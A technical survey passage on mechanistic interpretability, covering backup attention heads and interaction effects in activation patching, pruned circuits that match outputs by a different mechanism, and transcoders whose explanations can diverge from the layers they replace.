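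They also tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and added ten heads chosen by growth. Removing all fourteen did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads.

Random heads are an easy comparison, however. Choosing the ten heads by their single-ablation effect in the intact model did more damage than choosing them by growth in three of the eight models, and the gradient method did slightly more on average across model families. The test also counts damage that removing a head would have caused in the intact model. It therefore shows that choosing heads by growth finds important ones, but not that those heads are backups.

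### Interactions within ordinary patching results

Interaction effects also influence experiments that patch only one component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this from the four possible runs in which a component M and the rest of the model each receive either clean or corrupted activations:

noising effect = Y(all clean) − Y(M corrupted, rest clean)

denoising effect = Y(M clean, rest corrupted) − Y(all corrupted)

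interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Y is the logit difference, and later components recompute their outputs in every run. The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. A negative value means that M matters less when everything else is intact, which can indicate redundancy. The sign is reversed for pairs, where redundancy gives a positive interaction.

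The name mover 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9) has a denoising effect of 2.575 but a noising effect of only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The effects differ because the rest of the model makes up for most of the head's absence in the clean run, while nothing else supplies the right name in the corrupted run. The name mover 9.6 has a denoising effect of 1.085, which ranks second among the model's 144 heads, but it appears harmful under noising, where its effect of −0.473 ranks 142nd.

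Denoising, in turn, can miss components that noising detects. Induction head 5.5 has a noising effect of 1.082 but a denoising effect of 0.020. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so the components that would use the head's signal about a repeated name can make little use of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ |change in M| × |change in the rest| × maximum curvature

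The changes are the differences in M's output, and in everything that reaches later layers by another route, between the clean and corrupted prompts. The curvature measures how nonlinear the later computation is. If the curvature is zero, the interaction is zero too.

Noising and denoising agree more closely when the original and corrupted prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. But the methods can agree and still miss components. With swapped names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, while with unrelated names it ranked one of those heads, 5.5, second.

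In most compiled models, the effects of removing different components simply add up. Of 129 compiled programs in one benchmark collection, 99 had practically no interaction between any components. Success on such models is therefore little evidence that a search method can handle the backup heads in GPT-2.

Shi and colleagues had noticed that removing a circuit can do more damage than removing the whole model, and interactions also help explain why. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, since removing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing, so removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

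### Disagreement about which heads are backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how each known backup's effect changed when they ablated the name movers. The effect hardly changed for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. It increased most for two others, head 10.2 (from 0.05 to 0.31) and head 11.2 (from −0.36, which is harmful, to 0.24).

This finding may be compatible with the strong overall result for conditional co-ablation, despite the apparent conflict. An AUROC of 0.941 is possible even if some known backups do not respond strongly, and only half of the known backups were in the top eight. The measures also differ, since Wang and colleagues chose the backups by changes in their direct effects. A larger direct effect need not produce a larger total effect if later heads respond to it. A researcher should therefore check each head before calling it a backup.

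A positive interaction between two heads does not by itself show that one backs up the other. S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 have an interaction of 0.63 because removing head 8.6 changes the effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. Head 10.7 then does about half as much harm, but it does not take over any of head 8.6's function. Distinguishing backup from reduced harm requires the individual effects before and after the removal, as well as the interaction.

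### What patching one component at a time can establish

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) approaches the same problem by examining which internal states an experiment reaches. Suppose component A, with output a, feeds component B, with output b. Patching A makes B recompute b from the new a. Patching B leaves a at its clean value. Neither patch produces a state in which a has changed but b has some value other than the recomputed one.

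For example, let both clean values be 0 and let B simply copy A. Two explanations of the output are:

- y = a + b
- y = a + b + a(b − a)

Patching A to 1 also changes b to 1, and both explanations predict 2. Patching B to 1 leaves a at 0, and both predict 1. The explanations disagree only when a researcher sets both values. If the researcher sets a to 1 and holds b at 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

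The number of such undetectable differences grows quickly with the number of components. If each component responds linearly to earlier ones, and the possible explanations are all polynomials of degree three or less, two components allow 10 independent terms. Patching one component at a time can determine at most 7 of them, which leaves at least 30% undetermined. Five components allow 56 terms, and patching one at a time can determine at most 16, which leaves at least 71.4% undetermined.

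Real activations do not lie on exact lines, so single patches provide some evidence about every term. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found no completely undetectable term in this class. But in 171 of the runs, the term they expected to be hardest to see was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched two attention layers together. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and it measures only how visible an interaction would be, not whether the models contain one.

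To measure an interaction directly, they force both outputs and calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

where u and v are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 stands for the clean output. T is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

In GPT-2 small, with S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B, T was typically 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its size limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most control values were too close to numerical noise.

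This small interaction does not mean that the two groups work independently. Kadu and colleagues held the name mover's output fixed, but the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing what the name movers write. Searching for backups also requires letting later components recompute, because fixing a suspected backup's output would prevent it from responding to the removal. Once an interaction has been found, fixing the later components' outputs is useful for finding out which of them caused it.

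### The cost, and the need for a primary set

For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation takes 283 passes through the prompts, plus the clean run. Testing every candidate separately with each name mover takes 567 passes and gives a slightly lower AUROC of 0.927. The search took about six seconds on one graphics processor for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. With 16 prompts instead of 96, the AUROC was still 0.931.

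The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know the primary set. Missing some of its heads is a minor problem, since one name mover alone gave an AUROC of 0.94, but including the wrong heads is worse. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUROC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Noising is a poor way to choose the primary set, because backups can hide the heads that belong in it. Denoising ranked the three name movers as the top three heads, so it is a better starting point when this kind of redundancy is suspected. Measuring direct effects can also identify heads that write the answer. Neither method is reliable for heads that act earlier and depend on other components, so noising is more suitable for those.

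### Does joint removal take the model too far from its natural states?

Removing several heads together changes the residual stream more than removing one. Later layers may then respond to an unnatural combination of activations, and the extra drop in performance could be mistaken for evidence that the heads back each other up.

Several results suggest that this is not the main explanation for the IOI backups. Removing random sets of eleven heads did roughly as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so joint removal does not by itself produce a large interaction. The search also worked with other replacement values. Its AUROC was 0.974 for averages, 0.961 for resampled values and 0.963 for Gaussian noise.

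The response also begins well before the name movers are fully removed. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps and, at each step, measured the average damage from removing one backup. The damage was 0.047 with the name movers intact, 0.062 with their outputs cut by a quarter, 0.076 with them cut by half and 0.104 with them set to zero. For matched random heads, it stayed close to zero. In experiments on true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues also found that weakening two core neurons together could change later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone, even when the weakening was slight. Their explanation is that when only one neuron is altered, the other still carries the signal.

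These controls make a general reaction to damage unlikely, but they cannot exclude a pathway that only this removal activates. A researcher can look for such a pathway by repeating the joint removal with replacement values from matched prompts and checking whether the suspected backups' activations stay within their natural ranges. If the backups become important only when the name movers are missing, an explanation should list them as substitutes under that condition, separately from the heads that produce the answer in the intact model.

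## Circuits found by pruning that match the output another way

Pruning removes most of the model at once and lets an optimiser choose the parts to remove, whereas a researcher searching for backup heads removes a few chosen components together and looks for what takes over. Pruning often gives a small, readable circuit with a good score, but that circuit may compute the output differently from the full model.

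### How a learned mask finds a circuit

Each part of the model gets a mask, which is 1 if the part stays and 0 if a fixed value, such as its average, replaces it. The model's weights stay the same. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

task loss + λ × number of parts kept

The task loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the pruned model gives the right answer a high probability. A larger λ leads to a smaller circuit. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the optimiser adjusts a continuous number behind it. It keeps the part whenever that number is positive, and replaces the jump with a smooth curve when calculating gradients.

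Some masks make a network with random weights do well on image tasks, even though the weights are never trained.

The formula depends on the right answer but not on the full model, so a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes scores better than one that reproduces them. *S^3martCirc* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for output probabilities that differ from the full model's. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, which also requires the rest of the model to perform badly without the circuit. Neither addition rules out a circuit that works because the errors caused by removing parts of the model cancel out.

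### Removals whose errors cancel

Suppose a model has three parts and must choose between two answers on two equally common kinds of prompt. Part A adds 1.5 to the logit difference on both kinds. Part B adds 3.0 on the first kind and −3.0 on the second. Part C adds −3.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second.

| Parts kept | Logit difference, first kind | Logit difference, second kind | Average loss |
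|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (full model) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| A and C | −2.0 | 4.0 | 1.07 |
| A and B | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.86 |
| B and C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The search will keep only A, because that circuit has the lowest loss and just one part. This implies that B and C do not matter, yet removing just one of them makes the model wrong on half the prompts. The usual tests would not reveal this. A is sufficient, since it gives the right answers by itself, and necessary, since the model fails without it. Its outputs are also close to the full model's, and would be identical if C were the exact opposite of B.

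Leaving out B and C might be a fair simplification if they cancelled on every possible input. But the search tests removals only on prompts from one task, and a real model has a vast number of possible removals.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get simpler circuits by changing how they trained the model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

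They then pruned each model for each task, replacing every removed node with its average over the training text. A node was a single neuron, attention head channel, or entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. Unless they say otherwise, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

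The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the last token, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues call their circuits sufficient because they still do the task when averages replace everything else, and necessary because ablating their few nodes severely damages the full model. The example with A, B and C passes both tests, so a successful prediction about the full model is better evidence, because a spurious circuit would be unlikely to yield one. In one circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this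 average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, and chose those tasks because they seemed simple.

They also acknowledge that their circuits fail the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires, among other things, that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without harm. They defend using averages by arguing that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for removals picked at random, but the optimiser picks them by their effect on performance, so it will tend to find the exceptions.

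### A replication with less reassuring results

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiments on models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to match "he" or "she" to a name, to solve a simplified version of the IOI task, and to choose between a question mark and a full stop. On the first two, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

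Replacing nodes with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so the researcher used zeros for the remaining experiments. In hindsight, averages might have given circuits that were more faithful but had around 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

The researcher then invented a task that no model would have learned, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so a circuit's size gives some indication of whether the model has learned the task. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit would have a working mechanism for a task the model does not do.

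A mask can apparently redirect a distinction that the model already makes, such as the gender of a name, more easily than it can create one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) trained masks on an image classifier so that it would give images of one class the label of an unrelated class. The circuits kept 19% of the nodes and were right on 92.9% of new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy stayed near chance, at 52.5%.

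Even on the real tasks, the pruned circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name, as expected for choosing a pronoun. In a pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attended equally to all tokens, because pruning had removed every node that determines where it attends. The circuit still worked because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the full model attends to the name.

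Some nodes also changed their role:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| An early node in the IOI task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in the IOI task | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| An MLP output in the punctuation task | Distinguishes questions from other sentences | Does not distinguish them at the end of the sentence |

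A researcher who reads a node's meaning from its activations in the pruned circuit may therefore be describing something that exists only after pruning.

The circuits also generalised differently. In the simplified IOI task, a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", referring to Leo. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could solve them either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of prompts with names of different genders and 81% of prompts with names of the same gender, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule.

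The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and prompt orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, even though they scored well on the original prompts.

These results show that a circuit's small size, low loss and readable mechanism are not enough to establish that it is right. The string-closing circuit could still be right, since the results come from small models and from ablation with zeros.

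### What a small circuit gains from normalisation

Part of the explanation is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 unit in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to this direction and has a length of 20. The whole vector has a length of √(10² + 20²), or 22.4, so dividing by the length leaves 10 / 22.4, or 0.45, in the right direction. If pruning keeps two of the ten nodes and a perpendicular part of length 2, the total length falls to 2.8 and the signal in the right direction becomes 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. The signal has grown by more than half even though eight of the ten useful nodes are gone, whereas with the original divisor it would have dropped to 0.09.

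In the replication, the residual stream entering the final normalisation was smaller after pruning. When the researcher repeated the pruning with every normalisation scale frozen at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. The original circuits were therefore smaller partly because of rescaling.

Freezing the scale did not reliably lead to the right rule. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits of the larger model (3,072 residual stream dimensions) but worsened those of a model with 1,024. The researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could explain the difference.

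After pruning, Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, because the circuits' probabilities are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The rescaling would let a circuit that only slightly prefers the right answer reach a low loss, even with the normalisation frozen.

Exact freezing can also fail for numerical reasons. An average inserted at a token may make the residual stream much larger than in the full model, and dividing by the small original scale then produces very large values. Nine of Zhang's circuits collapsed to zero nodes during such training. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the full model's scale and the current one. This prevents normalisation from enlarging what remains after pruning but still lets it shrink a vector that has grown.

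### Is sparse training at fault?

The replication's findings count against the pruning method but not against sparse training. They leave open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits if the pruning were more faithful.

Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning suggests that sparse training does help. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

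recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also calculated the recovery for the opposite rule, which should be low. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 90%. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves a rise of 0.0009, the opposite rule recovers 10%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

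Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted only weights whose rules held up reliably on ten new samples of text. These made up 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from a sparse model in the replication, compared with 1.5% from its dense counterpart and 0.4% from Pythia-70M. Testing on text of every kind makes a rule less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one task. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and removing one weight at a time will miss any that have a backup.

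Zhang instead changed the goal of the pruning, training each circuit to reproduce the classifier's decisions rather than the correct labels. This target does not reward a circuit for correcting the classifier's mistakes. When circuits were trained on the correct labels, those in one heavily pruned classifier separated their classes with 90.4% accuracy, against 82.6% for the classifier itself.

The resulting circuits did identify parts that matter. Zhang removed 70% of the classifier's weights, then restored those in one class's circuit. This undid 93% or 81% of the damage to the classes' predictions, depending on how Zhang had chosen the weights to remove. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. This is good evidence of where a class's computation takes place, but weaker evidence of how it works.

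### Ablating random and worst-case subsets

Putting some of the removed parts back can also expose cancelling errors. In the model with parts A, B and C, removing only B or only C shows that both matter. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes defining inactive parts so as to exclude such cancelling pairs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a part as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same whether one removes it fully, partly, or together with any selection of other unimportant parts. The method samples random combinations because nobody can test them all.

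Random samples may miss the few combinations that do harm. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging combination. They worked with a four-layer language model of 67 million parameters and split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways, with these results:

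| Method of pruning | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", all other pieces removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form a plausible explanation but leave out the parts of the model that suppress other predictions. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and others detect that a pronoun may follow the verb. They also give the right answer for "The lady lost". The random removals did not reveal the omission, and a 14-piece circuit that the researchers had pruned with random removals also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since it is far more confident than the model when run alone and less confident under the adversary.

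A strong enough adversary can also break a good explanation, by combining many tiny effects of parts that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the outputs of their decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Their adversary had to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit accidents of a single text than in a test on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform when using the explanation.

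### Checks for an optimised circuit

Anyone who has found a circuit by optimisation should run at least these checks before treating it as an explanation:

1. Compare the activations and attention patterns of every retained part in the pruned and the full model. If they differ, describe the part by what it does in the full model.
2. Score the circuit against the full model's answers, including its mistakes. A circuit that does much better than the model is probably doing something else.
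3. Write prompts on which different rules give different answers, as the same-gender prompts do, and keep them out of the pruning.
4. Repeat the search with other starting masks and prompt orders. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) speaks of strong non-uniqueness when two equally faithful circuits have little overlap. In Zhang's experiments, the nodes common to two runs made up about 65% of all the nodes that either run selected, although the circuits were similar in size.
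5. Prune again with normalisation unable to enlarge the remaining signal, and report both circuit sizes.
6. Put back random subsets of the removed parts, then let an adversary choose the subset. Report how many steps it had, and how a larger circuit fares against the same adversary.
7. Run the same search on a behaviour the model does not have. If the circuit for that is nearly as small, the size of the original circuit is little evidence.
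8. Try a second replacement value. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prefers activations from matched prompts, because zeros and averages can produce circuits that compensate for the ablation. Gao and colleagues found that matched prompts gave good scores too easily, since the replacement activations still supply whatever the two prompts share.

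## Substitute layers that compute the same output differently

A pruned circuit can work differently from the full model, but it still consists of the model's own weights. Other explanations describe new layers trained to replace parts of the model. The most common kind is the transcoder, which researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It usually has many more units than the original layer, but only a few are active on any one token, which makes its activity easier to interpret.

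### Describing a computation instead of a representation

For an MLP layer with input x and output y, a transcoder calculates

a = σ(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

The encoder matrix W_enc determines what each unit, called a feature, responds to. The function σ sets weak activations to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec determines what each active feature adds to the output. Training minimises the error ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features.

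A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder but reconstructs an activation from itself. Olah argues that this makes it more forgiving, because any set of understandable directions that add up to the activation is a valid description of what it contains. A transcoder is meant to describe how a layer turns its input into its output, but it can use a different mechanism from the layer's even when its features are understandable and its errors on the training data are small.

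This is not a reason to prefer autoencoders for studying computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an autoencoder on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder.

### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder has to match the model's output at every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge. Olah's toy model shows that it can still diverge within a single layer. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input with two ReLU units:

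|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single point p, which has ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and contributes

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

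to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. The features for the first three inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

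Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the product p · x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and the transcoder's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), matching the network's. If the first input falls to 0.9, the network's outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so if the other features stay off, the transcoder's outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because each one depends on all three inputs.

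The Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output changes for a small change in each input, makes this difference visible. For the first three inputs at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Olah therefore suggests adding a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two layers' Jacobians. In the example, six entries are 1 instead of 0, so the penalty is 6, although the two outputs at p are identical. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of compute, but one can estimate the penalty by comparing how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty eliminated the memorised feature, though the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly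 distorted.

A transcoder can evade the penalty by adding features with very large weights and very negative biases. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1 but a slope of 100. Such a feature can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a sparsity penalty that depends on activation size. Olah's experiments used a penalty closer to a count of active features, which penalises such features more heavily.

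An exact match to the Jacobian may not be desirable. Olah believes that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help to represent others. A concept spread over ten neurons would then have one large effect on the Jacobian and nine small ones related to other concepts. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce the small effects too, so it is unclear how close a match to aim for. Olah presents the proposal as preliminary.

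Measurements on real models suggest that transcoders are far from a perfect match for the MLP layers they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original layer. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05, and they were less likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from different random starting values.

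By Olah's argument, a similarity of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the transcoder is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes to the input, not larger interventions. Some of the other features may be useful. For 75.6% of a large set of two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase, while single neurons almost never did. But they are unsure whether the model represents such phrases separately. Anyone who bases an explanation on a feature should at least check whether it copies a neuron or recurs in a second training run.

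### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

where a(k) contains the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→l) determines what they write to layer l.

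A cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent information only once when several layers repeat or amplify it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an 18-layer Anthropic model, which completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the analysis found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. However, its simpler account left out an interaction that the separate transcoders had shown, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another.

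Lange and colleagues built a network in which such a simplification is certainly wrong, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer detects whether the inputs in each pair differ:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

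The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1, so i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second transcoder used the intermediate values, as the network does.

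The problem appears in a simplified version of the lookup table, where one feature is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). This feature is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false. Three similar features cover the other inputs for which the answer is true, and i is the sum of all four.

| Situation | i in the network | i in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same input, with e set to zero after the first layer | 0 | 1 |
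| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1, an input outside the training data | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the network loses the answer because its second layer needs e. The lookup table has already read the answer from the original inputs.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages this. For each feature it adds

λ tanh(c ‖W‖ a)

where λ and c are constants, a is the feature's activation, and W joins all the vectors that the feature writes to different layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4, or 2. Four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The function tanh flattens out for large values, which makes the single feature cheaper still. If the training method simply fixes the number of active features, additional vectors cost nothing. In the first row of the table, a transcoder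 that followed the network's steps would need three active features, for e, g and i, while the lookup table needs one.

### Evidence from language models

If this incentive matters in practice, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early layers. Lange and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer in the same way, the number of active features was similar throughout the model. They also compared two existing sets of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer set, almost all of the measured contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while with separate transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth. Different developers had trained the two sets, so other differences between them may partly explain this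 result.

A larger model shows a milder pattern. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which could distribute 360 active features per token freely across the layers. The last layer received fewer than one on average. The third layer received 13.8, more than one would expect given how easy the early layers are to reconstruct. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received about as many, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16.

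Lange and colleagues also compared explanations of a single prediction. Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs from a standard software licence with "sell". The separate transcoders included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it shifted the predictions towards other "-ing" forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its account suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The intervention supports the idea that the model uses general knowledge of grammar here, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be right.

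One reader of an early version objected that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1. The third row of the table shows that such inputs can reveal the difference, at least for the simplified lookup table. Lange and colleagues replied that even agreement on every input would not be enough, because the steps could still differ. This difference matters in practice to someone who wants to intervene in the model, as in the second row.

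Another reader thought the licence example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the penalty makes such omissions likely in general, but agreed that they needed more cases. A more serious limitation is that their network is small. A lookup table can easily cover 16 inputs, but one covering a language model's inputs could be impossibly large, which would force a transcoder to keep more of the intermediate steps.

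### Checking attribution graphs in the original model

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model matched the original's top prediction on only 50% of test prompts, partly because small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

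To explain a particular prediction, Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model to that prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values from the original model. They also add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. The adjusted model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. They use it to draw an attribution graph whose nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs, and whose arrows each give the direct effect of one node on another.

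The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism. Suppose one entry of an MLP output is 3.0 and the transcoder's reconstruction is 2.4, which makes the error term 0.6. If removing a feature lowers the reconstruction to 1.4, the adjusted model predicts 2.0, because the error term stays at 0.6. The original layer may respond quite differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model.

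These tests change the activation of a feature, or of a group of similar features, and calculate the effect on the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then insert the changed outputs into the original model, run the later layers as usual but with attention patterns held fixed, and compare the results with the graph.

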